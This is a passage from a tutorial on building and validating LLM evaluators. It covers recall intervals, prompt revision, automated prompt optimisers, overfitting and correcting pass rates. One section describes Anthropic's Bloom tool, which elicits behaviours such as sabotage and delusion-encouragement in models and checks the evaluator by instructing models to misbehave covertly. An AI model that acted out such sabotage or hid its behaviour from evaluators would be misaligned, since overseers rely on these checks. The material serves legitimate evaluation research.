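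Adding labelled failures narrows the interval around fail recall, but slowly. The ticket team would need about four times as many failures, or 320, to halve the interval's width. SkillsMP recommends about 100 labelled examples, half of them failures, and warns that intervals become wide below 60. Even with 50 failures, an evaluator that caught 40 of them would have an interval from 67% to 89%.

Comparing two evaluators requires similar caution. Suppose the current evaluator catches 64 of the 80 failures and another evaluator catches 68. Both read the same summaries, so the useful evidence is in the failures that only one of them caught. Say the new evaluator caught ten that the current one missed, and missed six that the current one caught. Two equally good evaluators would split those 16 failures at least that unevenly about 45% of the time.

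Confidence intervals account only for chance in which examples were sampled. They don't account for wrong labels, or for failures in the test set being easier to spot than those in production.

### Setting an acceptance threshold

SkillsMP recommends improving an evaluator until both recalls exceed 90%, and treats a recall of 80% or lower as unacceptable. Drupal's *Trusting your judges* describes an evaluation tool for websites that run on the open-source Drupal system. On every site, the tool classes an evaluator as trustworthy only if both recalls are at least 90%.

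By those rules the ticket team's evaluator fails. Its fail recall is exactly 80%, so it misses even the lower limit by one summary. But its true recall could be anywhere from 70% to 87%, so a difference of one summary is a poor reason to accept or reject it. The evaluator would score 90% if it caught 72 of the 80 failures, but it would have to catch 78 for the whole 95% interval to lie above 90%.

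Yan prefers to compare evaluators with people. In *Product Evals in Three Simple Steps*, he prioritises recall on failures, asks for "decent precision", and counts an evaluator as a success if it has higher recall and consistency than human labellers. The ticket team's evaluator may already have higher recall than the experienced support agent, with 80% and 90% compared with the agent's 70% and 87%. However, they were measured on different summaries, and there were too few to be sure.

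*AI Evals* instead advises setting the targets according to the consequences of each kind of error. Suppose the ticket team produces 10,000 summaries a week, of which 500 are unfaithful, and has time to review 600 flagged summaries. An evaluator with a fail recall of 80% will flag 400 of the unfaithful summaries. The team then has time to review 200 false alarms from the 9,500 faithful summaries, so the pass recall has to be at least 97.9%. An evaluator with 90% on both recalls would meet Drupal's rule but flag 1,400 summaries a week, more than twice as many as the team can review.

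A J of 0.70 is workable if the team only wants to compare two prompts for the summariser, because no one then has to read the false alarms. The team does need to grade enough summaries to detect a difference that the evaluator shrinks by 30%. The same evaluator can still be useless for monitoring production.

A team can also drop a criterion that its evaluator can't apply. In *BiasTrace*, Ramineni, Rahmani and colleagues (2026) used an LLM to label behaviours in other models' written reasoning, such as overthinking or making assumptions about a social group. They compared its labels with human ones on 86 held-out examples and dropped two behaviours for which kappa was consistently below 0.3. They kept two others with kappas of only 0.30 to 0.46, which is weak agreement for labels that they then applied to about 250,000 pieces of reasoning. Kappa also falls when a behaviour is rare, so the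 two recalls would have been a better guide to which labels to keep.

### How Anthropic checked the evaluator in Bloom

AI companies also use evaluators to look for dangerous behaviour in their models. *Bloom* (Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2025) presents an open-source tool that Anthropic built for this purpose. A researcher describes a behaviour, such as sabotage or encouraging a user's delusions. One LLM invents situations that might bring it out and plays the user and any software tools while the model under test responds. An evaluator then scores each transcript from 1 to 10 for the presence of the behaviour. The main result is the share of transcripts that score 7 or more.

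While building the tool, the researchers read transcripts, noted the evaluator's mistakes and revised its instructions. Once the instructions were final, they scored 40 transcripts by hand, covering 12 behaviours that ranged from clearly absent to clearly present. About a dozen models then scored the same transcripts. Claude Opus 4.1 came closest to the human scores, with a rank correlation of 0.86 (1 would mean it ranked the transcripts in the same order), followed by Claude Sonnet 4.5 with 0.75. The researchers point out that they had refined the instructions by studying these two models' mistakes, which probably gave both an advantage.

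A high rank correlation doesn't guarantee correct results at a threshold of 7. An evaluator that scored every transcript two points lower than people do would rank them in the same order but miss every case that people scored 7 or 8. The researchers therefore grouped the scores into low (1 to 3), medium (4 to 6) and high (7 to 10). Claude Opus 4.1 and the human labellers agreed most consistently in the low and high groups. In the few cases where one score was low and the other high, the researchers found no systematic error. Some of those transcripts were highly technical, and others were ambiguous borderline cases.

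Forty transcripts are enough to show that the evaluator broadly tracks human judgment. With a sample this small, the 95% interval for the correlation of 0.86 runs from roughly 0.74 to 0.93. The sample is far too small to check each behaviour separately, because each has only three or four transcripts. An evaluator could be reliable on flattery and poor on sabotage, and this test might not detect the difference. Anyone using Bloom for a single behaviour would need a larger labelled set for that behaviour.

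The researchers ran another check that needed no hand-written scores. They instructed Claude models to show ten unusual behaviours, one at a time, and hid those instructions from the evaluator. Bloom scored the instructed model clearly higher than the ordinary one for nine of the ten. The exception was self-promotion, and the researchers read the transcripts and found that the ordinary model promoted itself about as often. This check tests the whole tool, including the invented situations, but instructed behaviour may be more obvious than behaviour that arises by itself.

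Evaluators also scored the same transcripts five times. The Claude models' scores, especially Sonnet 4's, almost never changed, while GPT-5's varied considerably. Consistency is useful when a score is close to the threshold, but it doesn't show that the score is right.

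## Improving the evaluator prompt with labelled examples

The ticket team revised its evaluator's prompt several times before the final test. Like the researchers who built Bloom, the team read its evaluator's mistakes and changed the instructions. It used the 160 development summaries for this. With the first prompt, the evaluator caught 39 of the 60 failures and passed 84 of the 100 good summaries, so it disagreed with the labeller on 37 summaries.

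### Revising the prompt by hand

The colleague who writes the prompt reads all 37 disagreements, with the ticket and both critiques on one screen, and sorts them by cause:

| Cause | Missed failures | False alarms | Example | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vague criterion | 9 | 3 | The prompt doesn't explain when a problem counts as solved. | Rewrite the definition or add a demonstration. |
| Missing context | 0 | 7 | An internal note records that a supervisor approved a refund. The head of support saw the note, but the program didn't send it to the evaluator. | Add the notes to the input. |
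| Wrong label | 2 | 2 | The head of support overlooked a date. | Correct the label. |
| Model error | 10 | 4 | The prompt covers the case and the ticket contains the evidence, but the evaluator overlooks it. | Reorganise the task or try a stronger model. |

The team corrects the labels before changing the prompt. Two of the four corrections change a fail to a pass and two change a pass to a fail, so the set still has 60 failures. The first prompt, unchanged, now catches 41 of them and passes 86 good summaries. The team has to rescore the first prompt against the corrected labels before comparing it with a new one.

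Rereading only the disagreements would bias the labels towards the evaluator, because nobody would review a wrong label if the evaluator had made the same mistake. The prompt writer therefore mixes the doubtful summaries with some whose labels matched the evaluator's verdicts, and the head of support regrades them all without seeing those verdicts.

Next, the team adds the internal notes to the input, which removes six false alarms. Then it turns to the vague criterion. Seven of the nine failures in that row have the same cause. In one ticket, a customer can't download an invoice. The agent replies, "I've regenerated it, so it should work now", and the customer never writes back. The summary reads "The agent regenerated the invoice, which fixed the problem". The evaluator passed it because the agent expected the download to work. The head of support failed it because nobody confirmed that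 it did. The prompt already warned that a promise doesn't show that something has happened, but this agent had acted, and only the result was unknown. The team adds three lines to the definition of a failure:

```
A summary may say that a problem is solved only if the customer
confirms it or a later message shows it. An agent's statement
that something should now work is not enough.
```

On the next run the evaluator catches all seven, but it also fails a good summary that it used to pass. In that ticket the customer's only reply was "Perfect, thanks!", which the evaluator didn't count as confirmation. The team leaves the rule unchanged for now, since an exception written for one summary may cause mistakes on others.

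Finally, the team looks at the model errors. The evaluator often checked the main claim and skipped a detail such as a date, so the prompt now tells it to check each statement in turn. By changing one thing at a time, the team can see what each change did:

| Version | Failures caught (of 60) | Good summaries passed (of 100) | Youden's J |
|---|---|---|---|
| First prompt, corrected labels | 41 | 86 | 0.54 |
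| Internal notes added | 41 | 92 | 0.60 |
| Rule about solved problems | 48 | 91 | 0.71 |
| Each statement checked in turn | 50 | 92 | 0.75 |

The team wrote the new rule after reading the seven summaries, so the seven extra failures don't prove that it works. Other tickets in which a customer never replied would be better evidence. When Husain finds an error, he looks for more examples that might trigger it.

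Husain followed the same cycle with Honeycomb using only a spreadsheet, as he explains in *Using LLM-as-a-Judge For Evaluation*. He sent the company's expert, Phillip Carter, a list of users' requests and generated queries, with the evaluator's critique and verdict on each query. Carter added his own critiques and verdicts, and Husain used the differences to revise the prompt. After three rounds, the evaluator agreed with Carter more than 90% of the time. About half of the queries were failures, so raw agreement isn't misleading here. The figure may still be a little high if the last round reused queries from earlier ones.

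The evaluator's critiques also changed how Carter graded. After reading them, he realised "I wasn't being consistent about how I judged certain edge cases". Husain has seen this happen repeatedly. It makes agreement harder to interpret, because agreement can rise when the prompt improves or when the expert starts grading more like the evaluator. Sometimes the expert is right to change, but a fluent critique can also persuade people when it is wrong. A team can guard against this by having the expert grade some new outputs before seeing the evaluator's assessment of them.

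### How prompt optimisers work

A prompt optimiser automates this cycle. It needs a starting prompt, labelled outputs and a measure to improve, such as kappa or J. Most optimisers use an LLM to propose changes, often one stronger than the evaluator. *PromptOps* (Kleinkop, Janusko and colleagues, 2026) tested several optimisers on evaluators.

GEPA, one of the best known, repeats four steps:

1. Run the current prompt on some labelled outputs and record what the evaluator wrote.
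2. Ask an LLM to read these records, reflect on the mistakes and rewrite the prompt.
3. Score the new prompt on a small batch, and on more of the data if it does well.
4. Keep the prompts that are strongest on different parts of the data, and use them as starting points for further rewrites.

The fourth step stops GEPA from discarding useful ideas too early. In the ticket example, one prompt might be best at catching wrong dates and another at catching unconfirmed fixes. GEPA can build on both, whereas an optimiser that kept only the prompt with the best average score would lose one of these strengths.

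SIMBA also keeps several candidate prompts and tests them on small batches. At each step, it uses records of how the evaluator handled earlier outputs to either add a rule to a prompt or change the prompt's demonstrations.

Rubric synthesis rewrites only the grading instructions. In Kleinkop and colleagues' version, an LLM reads a limited number of labelled examples and writes twelve new rubrics, six from scratch and six as revisions of the current one. The program scores all twelve and the current rubric on the same batch, then switches to the best new rubric only if it scores higher than the current one.

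Other optimisers keep the instructions fixed and search for better demonstrations. The ticket team has set aside 40 summaries for this purpose, and there are 91,390 ways to choose four of them, far too many to test. Simulated annealing starts with one selection and repeatedly adds, removes or replaces a single demonstration. It keeps changes that raise the score and sometimes accepts one that lowers it, though less often as the search goes on. Accepting a lower score helps it escape from a selection that no single change can improve. A tree-structured Parzen estimator instead builds one statistical model of the selections that scored well and another of those that scored badly, then tries selections that fit the first model better than the second.

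Kleinkop and colleagues compared 23 configurations of these methods, some of which ran two optimisers in sequence. The evaluators rated an online shop's chatbot on a scale of 1 to 5. With GPT-5.4-nano as the evaluator, SIMBA followed by rubric synthesis produced the smallest average error, about 0.48 points. With a Gemma 4 model, SIMBA alone produced the smallest error, about 0.50 points, and a larger SIMBA run used 40% more tokens without reducing it. Only two configurations, both versions of rubric synthesis, offered an efficient trade-off between cost and error on both models. Each configuration had only three runs, so the exact ranking is uncertain, but the results show that the best optimiser for one evaluator may not be the best for another.

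These results are more encouraging than Husain's experience. He wrote in 2024 that he usually adjusts prompts by hand and hadn't had much luck with optimisers such as DSPy, a framework that now includes both GEPA and SIMBA. In one experiment by Kleinkop and colleagues, GEPA and rubric synthesis each cut GPT-5.4-nano's error by more than half compared with the starting prompt, at least until the researchers changed the mix of conversations. A small search for demonstrations cut it by about a tenth. However, a program had written the starting prompt from a short description of the criteria. A prompt that a person had already revised against an expert's critiques would be harder to improve.

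### SPEAR, an optimiser that analyses errors with code

GEPA and SIMBA follow a fixed procedure. *SPEAR* (Lu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) describes an optimiser built at LinkedIn that works more like someone revising a prompt by hand, who can count the errors, group them and follow up a suspicion. The optimiser is an agent, meaning an LLM that chooses its own next step. It can run the current prompt on labelled data, write and run Python code to analyse the results, replace the prompt, or stop. If a new prompt scores worse than the best one so far, the program restores the best one.

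The researchers tested SPEAR on evaluators for LinkedIn's Hiring Assistant, which turns a recruiter's description of a job into structured fields. Each evaluator checks one aspect of the result, such as whether the job location is right. The agent had 94 labelled outputs to analyse in full. Another 130 served to score each draft, and for these it could see the labels and predictions but not the text. On three of the evaluators, Lu and colleagues ran SPEAR, GEPA and TextGrad seven times each. TextGrad is an older optimiser that uses an LLM's written criticism of errors to edit the prompt. The average kappas were:

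| Evaluator | SPEAR | GEPA | TextGrad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Job location | 0.48 | 0.26 | 0.16 |
| Employment type | 0.56 | 0.46 | −0.05 |
| Unsound inference | 0.90 | 0.87 | 0.64 |

SPEAR came first on all three, though its lead over GEPA was large only on job location. TextGrad was at a disadvantage because it used GPT-4o to write its revisions, while the others used GPT-5.4. The kappas are probably too high, since they come from the same 130 outputs used to choose the prompts. Repeating the runs was worthwhile, because in a separate comparison with a single run per optimiser, SPEAR scored only 0.25 on job location, barely ahead of GEPA's 0.22.

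The code also helped improve a different evaluator, which judged whether a conversational assistant had looked up the right information by choosing among five labels, such as "partial_missing_tool". With the starting prompt its kappa was only 0.20, because it gave the most common label to many outputs that belonged under rarer ones. SPEAR's first piece of code built a confusion matrix of the five labels. The agent found the pair of labels that the evaluator confused most often, read a few examples and rewrote the definitions to separate them. Then it built a new matrix and moved on to the next pair. Over four rewrites kappa rose to 0.34, 0.75, 0.85 and 0.95, and finished at 0.98. This was the best of five runs, and the worst reached 0.86. The scores are based on only about 50 outputs.

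For job location, SPEAR found a problem in the labels. The agent grouped the evaluator's mistakes by the location that Hiring Assistant had produced, and saw that many of these locations contained phrases about commuting. It then checked whether each recruiter had named a city. Some outputs asked for candidates within "commutable distance to US/EMEA". Nobody can commute to a region that large, but people had labelled these outputs as passes. The agent rewrote the prompt so that only places the recruiter had named counted as evidence, and added a rule against impossible commutes. After this one rewrite, kappa rose from 0.57 to 0.71. The run ended at 0.76, well above the seven-run average.

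A person who found this contradiction would ask the expert who wrote the labels about it. If the labels are wrong, the team should correct them, and if the expert had a reason for passing those outputs, the team should explain it in the prompt. SPEAR can't change labels or check them with the expert, so its prompt is based on a guess about what the expert wanted. A team that uses such an optimiser should read its analysis as well as the final prompt.

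Lu and colleagues also removed parts of SPEAR to find out which mattered. On the five-label task, one run without Python had a kappa of 0.21, compared with 1.00 for the full system in the same experiment. Giving the agent all the results as text instead of Python raised kappa only to 0.22. A ready-made confusion matrix didn't help much either, so Python seems to help because it lets the agent write new analyses as questions arise. The agent's instructions also matter, since a general coding agent with the same model and tools averaged 0.18 on job location, while SPEAR averaged 0.44 in the matching runs.

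The cleanest comparison uses Banking77, a public dataset on which a model sorts customers' messages to a bank into 77 categories. Averaged over three runs, SPEAR raised kappa from 0.79 to 0.93 on examples that neither method had used, while GEPA raised it to 0.82. This result supports the claim that SPEAR is good at separating categories that a model confuses, but because the task is classification, it doesn't show how well SPEAR improves the grading of free text.

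Neither Lu and colleagues nor Kleinkop and colleagues compared an optimiser with a person revising the same prompt using the same labels, which leaves a large gap in the evidence for optimisers. An optimiser that only rewrites text also can't add a missing internal note or correct a wrong label, and these two problems caused 11 of the ticket team's 37 disagreements. It makes sense to read the disagreements by hand first, repair the data and the input, and then try an optimiser on the remaining disagreements.

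### When the prompt overfits

A revised prompt's score on the development set tends to be too high, whether a person or an optimiser revised it. Suppose a team tries 20 prompts that would each catch 80% of failures in the long run. On 60 development failures, each prompt will do better or worse than that by chance. If the prompts' errors were independent, the best of the 20 would catch nearly 90%. Similar prompts make many of the same mistakes, so the real effect is smaller. But it grows with the number of prompts tried, and an optimiser can try far more than a person would.

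SPEAR's employment-type evaluator may have overfitted its development data. Lu and colleagues split the 130 scoring outputs into equal development and test halves and scored the final prompts on both. SPEAR's kappa was 0.82 on the development half and 0.38 on the test half, while GEPA's rose from 0.48 to 0.69, so GEPA had the better evaluator on the test half. GEPA's rise suggests that the test half wasn't simply harder. Lu and colleagues say the drop in SPEAR's kappa may be a sign of overfitting, but they think the small sample is the likelier cause. With only 65 outputs in each half, a few borderline cases can move kappa a lot. Either way, a team that saw only the development score would have trusted this evaluator far too much.

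Having the program restore the best prompt doesn't prevent this. None of SPEAR's 78 archived runs finished with a lower score than its starting prompt, but the restoring step guarantees that result only on the data used for scoring.

Revision by hand can overfit as well. Kochelka, Papáček and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Make More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the Input*, needed an evaluator to rate, from 1 to 5, how faithfully a sentence expressed a set of facts. They labelled 540 sentences and revised the prompt repeatedly while running it on DeepSeek V4 Pro Preview. Then they gave the finished prompt to several models and compared the results on 108 further sentences. The scores are weighted kappas, which penalise large disagreements more than small ones:

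| Evaluator | 540 tuning sentences | 108 new sentences |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.78 | 0.76 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, high reasoning effort | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| Kimi K3 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro Preview | 0.56 | 0.35 |

Only the model whose mistakes were used to revise the prompt did much worse on new sentences, which is consistent with overfitting. Part of the drop may be due to chance, since 108 sentences is a small sample. Even on the tuning sentences, switching from DeepSeek to Kimi with the same prompt raised kappa by 0.16, so a team whose revisions have stalled should try another model before writing more rules.

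Using the weaker evaluator, DeepSeek, could also have reversed the study's conclusion. Kochelka and colleagues wanted to know whether LLMs describe false facts less faithfully than true ones. False facts lowered faithfulness by only 0.05 points according to Kimi's scores, but by 0.18 points according to DeepSeek's scores for the same sentences.

General rules overfit less than narrow ones. "A summary must not say that a problem is solved unless someone confirms it" applies to every ticket, while a rule about regenerated invoices might help with only one summary in the development set. SPEAR's instructions forbid phrases such as "for this dataset" and call for a description of each concept with two or three examples instead of a long list of phrases. The ticket team can follow the same instructions when it edits the prompt by hand.

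### Why ten outputs can't settle the question

A separate test set helps only if it is big enough. In *Designing a Robust LLM-Based Evaluation System for Agentic AI in Drug Discovery*, Granqvist, Mercado and Genheden (2026) tuned an evaluator for ChatInvent, an assistant for chemists at AstraZeneca. Five experts had graded 30 of ChatInvent's answers on four criteria. The researchers drew demonstrations from 20 of these answers and tested the evaluator on the other 10. Each of the evaluator's scores counted as 1 if it matched the experts' majority, 0.5 if it was one step away and 0 if it was two steps away. The average rose from 0.80 to 0.86 with the demonstrations.

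Ten answers graded on four criteria give 40 scores, so an increase of 0.06 is a gain of 2.5 points out of 40, equivalent to five scores each moving one step closer to the experts' scores. If only those five scores had changed, luck alone would produce a result this one-sided about 6% of the time. If nine had improved and four had got worse by one step each, the average gain would be the same, but that chance would be about 27%. The four scores for each answer are also related, so they provide less evidence than 40 independent scores would.

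The sample of 30 answers also included none that a majority of the experts gave the lowest score for relevance or clarity, so the test couldn't show whether the evaluator recognises a completely irrelevant or unclear answer. Granqvist and colleagues acknowledge that the experts' time limited the sample. The demonstrations may well have helped, but another ten answers could easily have shown no gain.

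The optimiser built into *AlignEval* divides the labels equally between a development set and a test set. In Yan's example, the evaluator's F1 rose from 0.57 to 0.72 on the development set and was 0.73 on the test set, so the improvement seemed to carry over. But Yan warns that the two scores sometimes differ widely when each set has only 25 labels, and recommends adding more varied ones.

### When to stop revising

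The ticket team stopped after the fourth version of its prompt. The evaluator's labels still differed from the head of support's on 18 development summaries, but these had little in common, so each new rule would have helped with only one or two of them.

A team can always find another mistake to fix, so it helps to set the target recalls and a maximum number of rounds before starting. The team should also stop when a revision breaks about as many verdicts as it repairs. If the evaluator is still far from its targets by then, further rewording is unlikely to help, and the team could try a stronger model or split the criterion into two narrower ones. Husain has seen the process fail because the product's scope was too broad, the team used the wrong expert or wrote poor critiques, or people expected unrealistically high agreement. He tries to fix the underlying problem, but accepts that some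 teams will have to rely more on human labels.

After the team has settled on a prompt and a model, it runs the evaluator on the test set once. The ticket team's fail recall fell from 83% on the development set to 80% on the test set, and its pass recall fell from 92% to 90%. Drops this small could be due to chance or mild overfitting, and the team should report the test figures in either case.

Suppose the team had hoped for a fail recall of 90%. It could read the 16 failures that the evaluator missed in the test set and write rules to catch them, but those 200 summaries would then be development data. A second run on them would show only that the new rules fit the mistakes they were written to fix. To measure the revised evaluator, the team would need another 200 labelled summaries, with enough failures among them. Running several finished prompts on the test set and keeping the one with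 the best score causes a milder version of the same problem, because that score probably includes some luck. The team should use the development set to choose among them.

### Improving verdicts without rewriting the prompt

Labels can also improve an evaluator whose prompt stays the same. If it is consistently too lenient or too strict, a statistical adjustment may be enough. Maia Polo, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Human and LLM Judgments*, start from the probability that the evaluator gives to each verdict and use human labels to estimate what people would decide. For pass or fail, the simplest form of their method is a logistic regression:

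log-odds that people pass it = a + b × log-odds that the evaluator passes it

The log-odds of a probability p are ln(p ÷ (1 − p)). The labels determine a and b. Suppose they are −0.9 and 0.5 for a lenient evaluator. If the evaluator gives a summary an 80% chance of passing, its log-odds are 1.39. The adjusted log-odds are −0.9 + 0.5 × 1.39 = −0.21, which is a probability of 45%, so the verdict changes from pass to fail. With these values, a summary passes only if the evaluator gives it at least an 86% chance of passing.

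In this simple form, the adjustment moves the pass mark but keeps the summaries in the same order, so it can't help an evaluator that is equally confident about a faithful summary and an unfaithful one. Adding other features to the equation, such as output length, can change the order.

Maia Polo and colleagues tested six evaluators on two public datasets, using between 20 and 320 human labels to fit the adjustment. On average, the adjusted verdicts matched people's better than the raw ones did, and the adjusted probabilities were more realistic. Putting labelled examples in the evaluator's prompt did poorly by comparison. An ordinary logistic regression also beat the raw verdicts, so even a very simple adjustment can help. The main risk is that the equation doesn't fit the relationship between the evaluator's verdicts and people's, and a small set of labels may not reveal this.

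The method also showed that all six evaluators rated longer responses lower than people did. Earlier work, including Zarei and colleagues' comparisons of news summaries, had found that evaluators prefer longer texts, but people may prefer them even more. A team that penalised length without checking its human labels could therefore make its evaluator worse.

The probabilities are hard to get in practice. Some models report the probability of each word they produce, but this works well only if the evaluator gives its verdict without writing a critique first. Otherwise, the team can run the evaluator many times and count the verdicts. Maia Polo and colleagues used 50 runs per output, which would multiply the ticket team's costs by 50.

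A language model turns each piece of text into a list of numbers, called a vector, before processing it. Soft prompt tuning puts extra vectors in front of the text and trains them until the model tends to produce the human ratings, leaving the rest of the model unchanged. Janusko, Kleinkop and colleagues trained 32 vectors for each of three criteria on four small open models (*Parameter-Efficient Adaptation of LLM Judges to Human Annotation Policy through Soft Prompt*, 2026). Agreement with people rose in all 12 combinations of model and criterion. The tuned Qwen 3.5 9B also agreed with people more than two of OpenAI's models did, although those models had only a short rubric and no tuning.

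Some of these gains look large because the initial agreement was very poor. With the short rubric, Qwen 3.5 9B's agreement on toxicity was −0.40, far worse than chance. Replacing the rubric with the guidelines that the human raters had used raised it to 0.76. Soft prompts still did better than the guidelines in every case. However, Janusko and colleagues tried two ways of starting the training and reported whichever scored higher on the test set, so their best figures are slightly too high. For most teams, the number of labels needed is a bigger obstacle. The training used 9,615 rated responses, 24 times as many as the ticket team has. It also requires access to the model's internals, which rules out models available only through a company's interface. Nobody can read the resulting vectors to see what the evaluator has learned, and a team that changes models will probably need to train new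 ones.

A team can also combine several evaluators, which Yan suggests as a remedy for overfitting. A majority vote helped little with the evaluators that Jain and colleagues tested. A team can do better by using its labels to learn how to combine the verdicts, but flexible methods need a lot of labels. Seven evaluators that each answer pass or fail can produce 128 patterns of verdicts. The ticket team's 160 development labels would average 1.25 per pattern, far too few to estimate how often people pass the summaries that receive each pattern.

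*A Finite-Calibration Regime Map for LLM Judge Panels* (Zhu, Xie and Rao, 2026) compared a table of this kind with simpler methods, such as averaging the verdicts or giving more weight to the more accurate evaluators. Across four datasets with different numbers of labels, the simpler methods had the lower error in 16 of 20 comparisons, and the difference was statistically clear in 11. The table did better on artificial data in which the right answer depended on a particular combination of six verdicts, once there were enough labels to cover the combinations. When the researchers used the data to choose how many evaluators to include in the table, they usually included fewer than all seven.

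Zhu and colleagues recommend starting with one strong evaluator and a few simple ways of combining verdicts, and adding complexity only if it improves results on labels set aside for that choice. For the ticket team, adding two more evaluators of the same price would triple the cost of every verdict, and the team would have to use some of its labels to decide how to combine the verdicts. It would be easier to try a single stronger model first.

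## Correcting pass rates for the evaluator's errors

The ticket team runs its finished evaluator on 2,000 production summaries, and 1,730 pass, a raw pass rate of 86.5%. That figure reflects both the summariser's mistakes and the evaluator's. The team knows from the test set how often the evaluator wrongly passes or wrongly fails a summary, so it can estimate what the pass rate would have been if the head of support had graded all 2,000.

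### Working back to the true rate

The earlier equation for the measured failure rate has a counterpart for passes:

raw pass rate = pass recall × true pass rate + (1 − fail recall) × (1 − true pass rate)

Suppose 1,900 of the 2,000 summaries are faithful. With a pass recall of 0.90 and a fail recall of 0.80, the evaluator should pass 1,710 of the faithful summaries and 20 of the 100 unfaithful ones. The measured pass rate would then be 1,730 out of 2,000, or 86.5%, although 95% of the summaries are faithful.

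The team knows the raw rate and wants the true one, so it solves the equation for the true rate:

corrected pass rate = (raw pass rate + fail recall − 1) ÷ J

The corrected pass rate is the observed pass rate plus fail recall minus 1, divided by J. J is pass recall plus fail recall minus 1, which is 0.70 here, so the corrected pass rate is (0.865 + 0.80 − 1) ÷ 0.70 = 0.95. This is the Rogan-Gladen correction, which Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published in 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test.

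With these recalls, the raw rate is too low when more than two-thirds of the summaries are faithful and too high when fewer are. For example, a summariser that was faithful only 40% of the time would have a raw rate of 48%. As the true rate goes from 0% to 100%, the raw rate goes only from 20% to 90%.

A raw rate outside that range gives an impossible answer. If the evaluator passed 92% of summaries, the corrected rate would be 103%. Software usually cuts such a result back to 100%, but an impossible rate often means that the recalls are wrong or rest on too few labels. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) ran into this problem when estimating how often recommendation systems suggest items that aren't in a catalogue. For one catalogue, MovieLens, there were only three labelled examples of such items, and three of the four corrected rates fell below zero. The paper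 kept the raw rates as its main result.

The recalls should come from the test set. With the slightly inflated recalls from the development set (83% and 92%), the same raw rate would correct to 92.7%. The recalls must also use the same unit as the score. In *Catching One in Five* (2026), a study of AI agents that carry out transactions, the evaluator caught about a fifth of the known patterns of failure, but its score was per turn of conversation, not per pattern. The study therefore presents its corrected rates only as an illustration. It also didn't measure how often the evaluator passed good turns.

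### How uncertain the corrected rate is

If the team ignored the evaluator's errors, it would report 86.5% with a margin of 1.5 points either way, and that range would miss the true 95% entirely. A correct interval has to allow for chance in the labelled test set as well as in the production sample. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, apply a variance formula from research on disease testing:

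variance = [r(1 − r)/n + (1 − t)² × F(1 − F)/f + t² × P(1 − P)/g] ÷ J²

Here r is the raw pass rate, measured on n outputs, and t is the corrected pass rate. F is the fail recall, measured on f labelled failures, and P is the pass recall, measured on g labelled passes. The margin of a 95% interval is 1.96 times the square root of the variance.

The first term is ordinary sampling error in the raw rate, which shrinks as the team grades more production summaries. The second is uncertainty about the fail recall. It is weighted by (1 − t)² because the fail recall affects only unfaithful summaries, which are few. The third is uncertainty about the pass recall, which affects all the faithful ones. Dividing by J² enlarges all three terms. The evaluator's errors shrink differences in the true pass rate, and the correction scales them back up, along with the noise. At a J of 0.35, the same three terms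 would give a margin twice as wide.

The table gives the margin that each source of uncertainty would produce alone, for the team's actual test set and for one of the same size with fewer failures:

| Source of uncertainty | 80 failures, 120 passes | 20 failures, 180 passes |
|---|---|---|
| Raw rate on 2,000 summaries | ±2.1 points | ±2.1 points |
| Fail recall | ±0.6 points | ±1.3 points |
| Pass recall | ±7.3 points | ±5.9 points |
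| All three together | ±7.6 points | ±6.4 points |

Almost all the uncertainty in the corrected rate comes from the pass recall. An error of one percentage point in the pass recall moves the corrected rate by about 1.4 points, while the same error in the fail recall moves it by less than 0.1. Grading more production summaries would hardly help, because even an unlimited number would reduce the margin of error only from 7.6 points to 7.3.

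A margin of 7.6 points around 95% goes past 100%. Lee and colleagues add a few imaginary successes and failures to each count, which makes intervals from small samples more reliable, and cut the interval off at 100%. Their full procedure gives the ticket team an interval from 88% to 100%. The team can tell that its summariser is better than its raw score, but not whether one summary in ten is unfaithful or almost none.

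### Whether to label more passes or more failures

To correct a high pass rate, the team needs labelled passes more than the failures it used to revise the prompt. A test set with only 20 failures gives a narrower interval for the corrected pass rate than one of the same size with 80, but it gives a poor estimate of how well the evaluator catches failures. If the evaluator caught 16 of those 20, its true fail recall could be anywhere from 58% to 92%.

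Lee and colleagues suggest labelling a small pilot set, for instance ten outputs of each kind, and using it to choose the mix for the rest:

failures ÷ passes ≈ (1/r − 1) × √[(1 − F) ÷ (1 − P)]

For the ticket team, the rule gives a ratio of 0.22, or 36 failures and 164 passes out of 200 labels, with a margin of 6.7 points. The rule assumes that both recalls are close to 1. At the team's recalls, the variance formula gives its lowest value with about 13 failures, where the margin is 6.4 points, the same as with 20 failures. The exact mix matters little as long as most labels are passes.

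Planning only for a high pass rate would still be unwise, because the team also wants to notice if quality falls sharply. If the true pass rate fell to 70%, the margin would be 7.2 points for the set with 80 failures and 9.2 points for the set with 20.

Passes are easy to find in a system that mostly works. The team can keep its 80 test failures and have the head of support label about 190 more production summaries, about 180 of which should be faithful. That takes roughly three hours and reduces the margin at a 95% pass rate from 7.6 points to about 5.1. Since the new passes come from production, they also give a better estimate of how the evaluator treats ordinary summaries.

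### Tests of the correction

Lee and colleagues first tried the method on simulated data, where they knew the true pass rate. The simulated evaluator had a pass recall of 0.90 and a fail recall of 0.70. For each of 21 true rates from 0% to 100%, they generated 1,000 outputs to score and 200 labelled ones, and repeated this 10,000 times. The usual 95% interval around the raw rate almost never contained the true rate, except at the few values where the raw rate is nearly right. The corrected interval contained it about 95% of the time at every true rate. The simulation was designed to meet the method's assumptions, so this result confirms that the mathematics works when they hold.

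Their test on Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two anonymous models' answers, is harder. The researchers estimated how often each of six models beat a randomly chosen opponent, with GPT-4.1-mini as the evaluator and people's votes as the truth. They used 10% of the votes to measure the recalls and the other 90% to check the result, and repeated the split 100 times. The raw win rates were biased for all six models, and the correction brought the average bias close to zero. The 95% intervals contained the true win rate in 95% to 99% of splits, but they were 18 to 27 percentage points wide.

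The correction removes bias, but it adds enough noise that it can make a ranking worse. With Gemini 3 Flash as the evaluator, the raw scores never put all six models in the right order, while the corrected scores did so in 37% of splits. With GPT-4.1, the raw scores were right in 86% of splits and the corrected ones in only 46%. When the researchers used 40% of the votes as labels, the correction helped GPT-4.1 too, raising the share of splits with the right order from 61% to 75%. A team that only wants to know which system is best, and whose evaluator already orders systems well, may do better with the raw scores.

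### Prediction-powered inference

The main alternative doesn't estimate recalls at all. Prediction-powered inference (PPI) measures how far the evaluator's pass rate is from the human one on a labelled sample, then adds that difference to the raw rate:
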